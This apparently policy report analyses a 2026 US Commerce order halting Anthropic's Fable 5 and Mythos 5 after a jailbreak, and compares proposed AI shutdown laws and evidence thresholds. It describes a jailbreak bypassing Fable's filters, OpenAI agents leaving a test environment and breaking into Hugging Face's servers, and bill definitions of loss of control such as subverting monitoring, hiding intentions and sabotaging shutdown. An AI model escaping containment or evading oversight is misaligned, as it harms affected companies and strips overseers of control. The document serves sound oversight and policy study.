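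The legal grounds Commerce cited fit the order badly in other ways. The military-intelligence regulation covers a defined set of countries, but the order applied to foreign persons from everywhere, so a Canadian paralegal needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give Commerce's risk finding a factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on this ground unprecedented. The case is also weaker because Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, already offered the particular ability described in Amazon's report.

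The four House members pointed out that the 2018 Act requires interagency consultation and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging, and they asked whether Commerce had followed these steps. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review. "Is informed" letters may not generally need one, but it is unclear whether Commerce could use a letter to avoid a procedure that Congress attached specifically to the power over emerging technologies.

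The House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. That vote also counts against the theory that remote use is already an export. Commerce could reply that the bill targeted the rental of advanced chips through the cloud, and that its supporters were not thinking about chatbots.

That reply may hurt Commerce more than it helps. Someone who rents a chip can run almost any program on it, whereas Fable's users can only send requests and read the answers. If the law has to change before renting the chip counts as an export, it is hard to see how asking Fable a question already does. A court would still give more weight to what Congress meant in 2018 than to what one chamber thought was needed in 2026.

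BIS's later conduct also suggests that it was not confident in the theory behind the June letter. In November it issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which BIS (2026) presented as a way to stop foreign companies from evading export restrictions through data centres in third countries. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, the rule requires a licence to export or transfer the chips themselves if the sender knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a lot of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. It does not treat remote use as an export, which would have been a simpler approach. The same rule also deleted the export classification for model weights, which dated from the Biden administration and which BIS had already stopped enforcing.

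### The checks that were missing

Commerce published no reasons for the order. Anthropic said even the letter it received gave no specific details of the security concern. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained and published it four days later. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the confirmation did not explain why Fable's users had lost access. Kessler answered questions in Congress more than two weeks after the order had ended.

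Anthropic had no hearing before or after the order, and nobody independent weighed the evidence at any stage. Ninety minutes is too little time to examine a technical report, reproduce its findings and answer them, even if it is enough to switch off a model. The company could respond in the meetings that followed, but its models were offline throughout, and it had to persuade the same department that had issued the order.

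The order also had no end date. Commerce never had to show that the danger continued, and the House members had to ask what criteria it would use to restore access. When Lutnick partly relaxed the order, he reserved the right to tighten it again if circumstances changed.

It is harder to say whether the government treated Anthropic and its rivals equally. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Anthropic argued that the same standard would stop nearly every new model in the industry. Officials did ask OpenAI to limit its launch of GPT-5.6 later that month, so Anthropic was not the only company they worried about. But they made that request before the launch, whereas Anthropic received a binding order after its models were released. Representative Gregory Meeks complained in July that the administration was making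 major policy through private letters to single companies instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone.

The difference invited suspicion because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein writes that, to Anthropic, the order looked like an overreaction at best and more punishment at worst. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, was also unsure of the motive, according to Steptoe. This does not show that the order was retaliation, but officials had no good way to disprove it without a published standard.

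### A lawsuit, but not from Anthropic

No judge reviewed the order before it took effect, and the first challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reported Legion's claims that it had a contractual right to use Fable, that Fable was integral to its platform, and that the order went beyond what the export statute allows. Legion also argued that the model and its answers fall under IEEPA's exemption for informational materials.

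Commerce lifted the order a week later. That may have removed the best chance of a ruling on whether it was lawful, because courts are usually reluctant to rule on an order that no longer affects anyone.

Anthropic does not appear to have explained publicly why it didn't sue. On 12 June it called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible. HSF Kramer says the company chose to cooperate, and suggests that other businesses in its position may also get faster results from negotiation than from a lawsuit. Several reasons are plausible. The 2018 Act blocks most of the usual routes to court, the letter threatened prosecution, and a lawsuit could easily have outlasted the ban, which Commerce could end at any time.

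Negotiating had a price, though. Lutnick's letter of 26 June recorded that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. By the end of the month the company had promised to:

- give the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards
- tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share its reports on misuse before publishing them
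- set up teams for joint research and supply a significant amount of computing power for government tests

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. Some of these seem sensible, and Anthropic described the commitments as building on almost two years of cooperation. It may well have offered many of them anyway, but a company whose best product is offline cannot easily refuse, and no law limited what Commerce could ask for in return for lifting the order.

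If other companies make the same choice, the government could use this theory repeatedly without a court ever testing it. The company with the most to lose from an order has the most reason to settle quickly.

### Users and allies

Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Most could switch to something else, including Anthropic's older models. Losing it was a bigger problem for a business like Legion, which had built its product around Fable. After Fable returned, programmers found it more restrictive because the new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time, also wrongly flags routine coding and debugging requests more often.

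The order also hindered security work, which it was supposed to protect. Glasswing's partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, which they were using to find vulnerabilities before attackers did. Several allied governments had been relying on Mythos to check critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic's foreign employees could not use either model without a licence during those two weeks, while the company was trying to fix the problem officials had raised.

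Allied politicians took the order as a warning about depending on American AI. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a country that relies on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". A few days before the order, the White House had directed US national security agencies to make sure no company could cut off an AI system they depended on. Just Security points out that the order subjected allied governments to the kind of cutoff the United States was trying to prevent for itself. Ball called the order baffling because the same administration had been loosening controls on the sale of advanced chips to China.

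### The case for acting that Friday

The best defence of the order relies on Anthropic's own description of its technology. The company says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model behind a set of filters. Amazon, which had a financial stake in Anthropic's success and good reason not to exaggerate, had found a way past those filters. Officials could not know that evening how much more the technique might unlock. If criminals or a foreign intelligence service discovered it over the weekend, improving the filters on Monday would not undo their attacks. If Anthropic had refused to act, officials had no other obvious way to stop the model in time.

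This is a good argument for a short halt, but it gets weaker as the halt goes on. Suppose again that a needless halt does 1 unit of harm a day and that stopping a dangerous model would prevent 50 units. Officials could then justify one day offline on a 2% chance of danger, but they would need about 26% to justify eighteen days. Meanwhile, they could reduce their uncertainty by testing whether older models produced the same results. That should take days at most, and according to Anthropic, older models did produce them.

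The argument is also much stronger for Fable than for Mythos 5. Mythos went only to selected partners, who already had a version with fewer safeguards and so had little need to get past Fable's. The discovery of a flaw in Fable's filters did not make them more dangerous. The government may have had a separate reason to worry about foreign access to Mythos, but Sacks's account of the jailbreak does not include one.

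## Bills and proposals for a dedicated halt power

The June order stopped Fable and Mythos under an export-control law. Members of Congress have since introduced two bills that would create an explicit power to stop a dangerous model. The AI Kill Switch Act would give that power to the Department of Homeland Security, and the FRONTIER Act would give it to the Commerce Department. Anthropic has proposed its own versions, and a second House group, Senate negotiators, California and some British MPs have made less developed proposals. None of these bills or proposals was law at the start of December 2026.

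### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require companies to keep a working way to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it in an emergency. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the department that helps defend computer networks.

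The second requirement depends on the first, which is easy to overlook. The Washington Examiner piece that dismisses the whole idea as science fiction describes a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers. A legal order would not stop such a system unless the company had already built another way to switch it off.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a system, offers it to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Taken literally, the revenue test excludes every new model, because a model released this June earned nothing last year. The bill makes more sense if one successful product brings a company and all its expensive models under the bill, including unreleased ones. But the text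 doesn't settle this, and a company under an order would argue for the literal reading.

The Secretary could also change who is covered, because the department would have to update both definitions by regulation within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, taking into account the burden on small businesses and what the systems can do. These updates would help the law keep up with the technology. They would also let the official who issues the orders influence who can receive them, although the need for a regulation makes it harder to add one disliked company quickly.

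To issue an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
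- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill's examples of loss of control include a system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions without permission, subverts its monitoring, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. The bill requires harm only for its second kind of incident, not for loss of control. A coding assistant that edits a permissions file to finish a job faster has arguably changed a safety restriction without permission, so the Secretary could issue an order concerning a model with millions of users. The company's main defence would be that the bill requires any order to be proportionate to the incident.

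In other ways the trigger is too narrow. The incident must already have happened, so the Secretary could not act on even a good warning. It must also have happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The red-teaming exemption may not cover this attack, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers. But OpenAI could still rely on "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

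The June case fits even less well. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, but nobody had died and no AI had disobeyed a shutdown instruction. A jailbroken model usually does what its user asks, which is a different problem from a model pursuing its own goals. Yet *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both cases. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the sponsors probably drafted most of it with other dangers in mind.

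Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto it. That would still be more consultation than in June, when Commerce acted without any interagency review.

The Secretary could order a company to stop running a system, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. When writing its rules, the department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. That last option would be important for a hospital or electricity company that cannot suddenly go without a model. Neither list includes stopping a training run, but the lists are only examples and the Secretary may order any proportionate action, so the Secretary could still try to halt training.

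A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance through an audit or inspection. Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. For a company that barely meets the $500 million revenue test, $20 million is nearly 15 times its average daily revenue from the system. For one that earns $50 billion a year, it is about 15% of daily revenue, and paying the fine for a few days might cost less than switching off the product. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and few companies would defy a resulting court order.

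The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. The bill doesn't entitle the company to see the evidence. It also sets no deadline for the court to rule, so the company has no guarantee that anyone but the Secretary, who issued the order, will review it in the first week.

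The bill also sets no time limit on an order and no duty to lift it once the danger has passed, so an order could be as open-ended as Commerce's June letter. The Secretary would have to report each order and the finding behind it to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report, and Congress would not vote on the order.

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, which ends when the new Congress begins in January. He told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that this was feasible, Broadband Breakfast reported. If the bill doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then be in a better position to push it, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there.

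### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House in July. Most of the bill concerns published safety plans, audits and incident reports. One section covers the halt power, but its design is much more complete than Lieu and Moran's. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes how the halt power would work.

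The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. "Imminent" means only that the risk is "present or impending", which leaves a lot to the Secretary's judgement.

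Commerce could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. It would first have to notify the company and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding. It would expire after 90 days, and Commerce could renew it only by making a new finding. One provisional order followed by one final order could keep a model offline for 135 days before any renewal.

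The Secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it, and lift it once the company met them or the risk had passed. The company could ask for a fast hearing within the department, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal district court in Washington. Congress would receive every order and a report twice a year on how Commerce was using the power. Almost none of these safeguards were available to Anthropic in June. Violations would cost up to $10 million each per day, and wilful ones would be crimes.

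The bill would also make this section the only means by which any federal official may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This provision is meant to prevent a repeat of June, and I expect it to matter more than anything else in the section. But an official who found the new procedure inconvenient could still describe the danger differently and send another export-control letter. One of the grounds for the June letter was the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, which isn't obviously a catastrophic risk.

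The definitions would also have weakened Anthropic's best argument in June, that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Under the bill, information the public can already get elsewhere doesn't count towards a catastrophic risk, unless the only other sources are general-purpose AI models. Anthropic could still have argued that help several rivals offer to everyone is "publicly available" in the ordinary sense.

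The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting later refinement such as reinforcement learning. Commerce could raise this threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the bill would not cover those models. It also may not cover a training run until the run passes the threshold.

The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by Commerce to assess how well a company manages its risks. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. This would give the government a source of evidence that neither the company nor a political appointee controls. But 72 hours is a long time in an emergency. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of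 Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for four days in July, so a referral made at the deadline would have come after most of that period had passed.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that the emergency power applies only to risks of this size. Otherwise, a model's escape from a test would lead to a mandatory report. The July attack caused no known deaths and far less than $1 billion in damage. But Commerce would not have to wait for damage on that scale, because the bill covers what a model might foreseeably do. Commerce could have argued that agents able to break into one company over a weekend might break into a more important one next.

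### Anthropic's proposals and the aviation comparison

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI regulation should follow the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the US. Outside experts would test powerful models, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that fell short of high safety standards. He would limit this power to four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and protect companies against political favouritism.

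The comparison with aircraft works well for a model's release but less well for the period before it. An aircraft cannot fly while it is still in the factory, but OpenAI's prototype broke into another company's servers before it was released. A regulator that inspects models only at release would miss such accidents.

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. On blocking models, the company offers a menu of options and not a single recommendation. An agency could act in four situations:

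- the developer has not completed and published the required safety reports or independent evaluation
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use.

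The framework suggests three safeguards against abuse. The agency would have to sue to obtain these remedies, rather than impose them itself. If a catastrophe were imminent, the court might hear the case on a fast track, or the agency might be allowed to act first, with its measure lapsing after a set period unless a court upheld it. The framework doesn't say how long that period should be.

Under the next safeguard, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on the four listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. The framework would also require the agency to hold all models of equivalent ability to the same standards, and would let a developer challenge a remedy in an expedited court case.

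Cabined discretion would probably have prevented the June order, because the framework disqualifies evaluators with a financial interest in the developer. The warning came from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, so officials would have needed an independent evaluator to confirm it before acting. That delay might have been good, given what Anthropic's later tests found, but it could have been disastrous if Amazon had found something much worse. Anthropic presents the safeguards as options to combine, so legislators don't have to adopt them all. Court enforcement with a provisional measure would allow a much faster response.

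In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill, which Politico had obtained. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the bill would let a judge in Washington halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. A company spokesperson, quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), called the draft's contents "sensible policies".

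This power is narrower than the one in the June framework, under which an independent evaluator's finding of a significant risk could have been enough, even if the danger was not imminent. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting a power that officials have already used against it. But it did not invent the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, which match those in the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53.

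### Outlines, drafts and a British amendment

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with due process for developers. The sponsors are still writing the bill, and the scope of this authority will depend heavily on how they define "serious", which could cover harm far smaller than 50 deaths.

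Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would also let the government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe. A company could challenge a block in federal court. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

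California made recommendations on 18 November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* says they include baseline safety standards set by the state, and groups them with the federal proposals that would allow emergency shutdowns. If a state had its own halt power, it and the federal government might reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but Trahan's summary does not list emergency orders among the barred subjects. Under a revised summary that Trahan released in November, states could keep stronger laws, Broadband Breakfast reported.

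The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill published on 4 December by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, relies more on prevention. It would require independent safety tests before a company uses or deploys a powerful system and would ban the most dangerous systems outright.

British MPs aimed their proposed amendment at data centres. The UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September, according to Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. A power over data centres in Britain could stop any model running there, whoever built it. The title's objection, that a British switch would do nothing about systems built in the United States, is therefore weak against such a power, though it is right about models that run on American servers.

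### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | What it reaches | Review | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Models in use; unclear for internal use; training not mentioned | Secretary reconsiders; D.C. Circuit | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Training, internal use and release | Fast hearing in the department; federal district court | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
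| Anthropic's framework (June) | An agency or a court, depending on the option | One of four violations | Release and use; training not mentioned | Court approval or expedited challenge | Provisional measures lapse unless a court upholds them |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | A judge in Washington | Imminent threat to over 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage | Release and use | A judge makes the decision | Not reported |
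| SAFE AI Act outline | Federal government | Serious and immediate danger | Dangerous frontier models | Due process promised | Awaits bill text |
| Senate draft | Federal government | Model judged unsafe | Release | Federal court | Awaits bill text |

Only the FRONTIER Act clearly covers training runs and internal deployment. Anthropic's framework might cover internal deployment, since it uses "deploy" for both a company's own use of a model and public release. Covering internal use is important because the worst known incident so far involved a model that was never on sale. A power limited to released models would also give companies a reason to keep a risky model in-house, where it could still do a lot of work for them and outsiders would be slower to notice a problem.

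### Whether to legislate in advance

Supporters of these bills argue that without them, governments will improvise with laws written for other purposes. In April 2026, The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) warned that California's and New York's laws dealt with routine oversight and that nobody had proposed a law for use in a crisis. Ten weeks later, the Commerce Department used export-control law, which Lieu's office says it had to apply "awkwardly". Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarising Rozenshtein, says the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for when to use it.

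Another argument for legislating early is fairness. Officials who improvise a procedure know which company it will apply to and can shape it to help or hurt that company. Legislators who write the rules beforehand can only guess who will receive the first order. Only a handful of companies build these models, so they may guess correctly, but it is still harder to rig a general rule than a letter to one company.

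In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the campaign group ControlAI imagines a regulator who has evidence of an imminent emergency and needs to stop several companies at once. The group says no infrastructure exists for this. ControlAI also worries about human extinction, but its practical point applies to much smaller dangers too. Officials need to know in advance whom to call at each company, and the company needs to know that the call is genuine.

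Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll suggests public support for making companies install a switch, but it is weaker evidence that voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to control it.

The sceptics mostly object to the design and to the habits it could create. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use such a power, what they would shut off and when it would be justified. This is true of the proposals as a group, which variously give the decision to Homeland Security, Commerce or a judge. Some require an incident, while others require only a risk. The target is also uncertain because, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) explain in *AI Kill Switches*, a shutdown could take place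 at any of several layers of the technology.

Supporters can fairly reply that the FRONTIER Act answers all three questions, though it answers the last one loosely. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

Frazier's other warning is harder to address with better drafting. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, he argues that fear of AI could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency exists. History gives his argument some support. Two law professors conclude in a chapter abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026) that many American emergency powers have become "near-blank checks" for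 the executive. According to a lecture published by the Institute for Law & AI, AI crises will expand the president's emergency powers further.

Supporters reply that the government already has a halt power in practice, that it used this power in June without meaningful limits, and that this version will survive if Congress does nothing. The reply is strong, but it depends on a new law replacing the old methods. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave export-control letters untouched, so an administration could choose whichever route was more convenient. The sceptics are right that this bill would add a power without removing one. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause meets much of the objection, despite its gap, and any other bill would need a similar clause.

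Another worry about legislating early is that Congress may not know enough. For this reason, Amodei thought in 2023 and 2024 that AI safety rules might impose pointless paperwork and miss the most important dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, but still advises against writing rules today for much more powerful systems that may come later.

His caution applies mainly to triggers and thresholds. A limit of 10²⁶ calculations can go out of date, and a list of dangerous behaviours may leave out the one that matters. Congress could require written reasons, a hearing and an end date now, without predicting how AI will develop, and review the trigger every year or two. It would have to revise the trigger itself or limit how far officials could change it, since an agency that can rewrite its own trigger has most of the freedom that the sceptics fear.

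If Congress waits, it might write the law in the week after a disaster, when legislators would be frightened, the public would want action, and a company asking for a hearing would get little sympathy. Sceptics who expect emergencies to produce bad laws therefore have a reason to want the limits in place before one happens. Congress could begin by restricting how Commerce uses its existing letters, without creating any new power. That would protect companies from a repeat of what happened in June, but it would leave officials with no good way to stop a model if the danger were real.

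## The evidence needed to order a halt

A law can set any of four triggers for a halt: an event that has already happened, a measured capability, a company's failure to have its model tested, or an official's judgement that danger is imminent. Officials can usually act sooner under a looser trigger, but a court then has less to check. With any trigger, an official also has to decide how strong the evidence must be, and may have little more than a single test result to go on.

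### An event that has happened

An event trigger, such as the covered incident in the AI Kill Switch Act, takes effect later than other kinds of trigger, but it has the advantage that events leave evidence. If an order rests on ten deaths or $100 million in damage, a judge can examine medical records, invoices and server logs to assess whether the model caused the harm.

Other parts of the same trigger are easier to apply too broadly, such as the one covering a system that hides an "intention" from a monitoring tool. Logs can show that a model deleted a record, but not always whether it did so to hide something or by mistake, and each side could find an expert to support its reading. Legislators could reduce this problem by listing acts that engineers can observe, such as switching off a monitor or contacting a machine outside the test network.

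A halt that requires an incident must also wait until someone reports the incident. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted two and a half days. The bill would require the department, when writing its rules, to consider milder measures that apply when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. But that passage covers what companies must be able to do, and the power to issue orders still depends on an incident. Congress could let the Secretary order the milder measures on a credible risk and keep full shutdowns for actual incidents.

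### A measured capability

A capability trigger allows a halt before anyone gets hurt. Congress might allow one when a model can break into a well-defended test network without help. A judge could check whether the testers ran the agreed test and reported the result correctly, but would find it harder to decide whether the model is dangerous, which also depends on its safeguards and on who can use it. Once several companies' models meet the trigger, officials can choose which company to enforce it against.

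The best-known measure of general ability illustrates the trouble a numerical threshold could cause. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of completing a task from the time the task takes experts, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

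Suppose a law allowed a halt once a model's time horizon reached 24 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the spread between human testers would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With such an error, the true horizon of a model measured at 24 hours could be anywhere from about 10 to 55 hours. Taking people's failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%, so this change in method alone could put a model measured at 20 hours over the threshold.

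The growth rate was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore decent evidence in an argument about a general slowdown, which depends on how fast the whole field is advancing, but poor grounds for halting one particular model.

Equal steps on this scale also don't mean equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that allowed a halt whenever a model had ten times its predecessor's horizon would treat these two gains as equal.

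Tests are also becoming too easy for the latest models. In January, METR (2026) wrote that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that these models could not complete. Officials cannot use a test that nearly every model passes to identify which one to worry about. METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, but in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

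Evidence for a halt is hard to obtain partly because people have to grade open-ended work by hand. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a task in which models designed new tests of AI and METR's researchers, who scored them, considered none useful. Newer models are still "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. A developer facing a halt would call even fair grades opinion, and a judge could not settle the dispute by rerunning the test. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

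High scores on tidy tasks can overstate what a model does in practice. METR noted in January that all of its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. None of the tasks in METR (2026) involved going back and forth with a person. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

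This gap is less reassuring about hacking than about research or management. Hacking is more like a benchmark task than most office work is, because a break-in either succeeds or fails and an attacker can keep trying. A halt law would do better to rely on direct tests of dangerous abilities than to infer them from general scores.

Developers could also train a model to score just below the limit. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals for slowing AI development, recommends including some private benchmarks, which are harder to game. But a company cannot easily challenge a test it has never seen, so a court might need its own expert to examine the test in confidence.

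### A breach of a testing duty

A law can also base a halt on whether the developer let the government test its model, rather than on evidence about the model itself. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require developers of advanced systems to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that didn't comply could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

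This trigger applies before release and is the easiest of the four for a judge to check, since the company either handed over the weights or didn't. But it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A careless company can have a harmless model, and under Hawley's bill a company that cooperated fully could release one that did terribly on the tests, because developers have to take part but don't have to pass. The ban also covers only release outside the company, so OpenAI could have continued its internal use of the prototype behind the July attack.

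An official can abuse a testing duty by making it impossible to meet. Hawley's bill lets the Secretary of Energy ask for whatever is "necessary to carry out the program" and gives the company no minimum time to reply. An official who wanted to put a company in breach could demand a huge amount of training data within days. A court would therefore have to decide whether the demand was reasonable as well as whether the company met it. Reasonableness would be easier to judge if the law listed the required records and set the deadline in advance.

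### An official's judgement that danger is imminent

A judgement trigger allows the earliest halt, because the official needs no incident, agreed test or broken rule. It is also the most likely to apply to a danger that lawmakers did not foresee, but an official can stretch it to cover almost anything.

Rozenshtein called the legal authority for the June order plausible and the facts behind it murky. Other orders of this kind could probably be described the same way. When the law requires only that an official see a serious risk, an order is easy to justify legally, but whether it is warranted depends on facts that the official may keep secret. CEPA asked afterwards who decides that a threat is serious enough, and on what quality of evidence.

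A judge can check whether the official wrote down reasons at the time, and whether those reasons would apply equally to other models, even though the judge cannot observe an imminent danger. Comparing models helps guard against favouritism. If an official cannot answer an objection like Anthropic's in June, that the same standard would stop nearly every new model, the official may be applying a standard other than the stated one.

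Lifland and colleagues would ideally have outside assessors estimate the risk each company creates. The government might then require companies to keep existential risk (human extinction or something comparable) below 1% a month. Lifland and colleagues concede that such subjective assessments are less robust to a malicious or incompetent government. A court would struggle to check the estimates because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to compare them with.

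### How sure an official has to be

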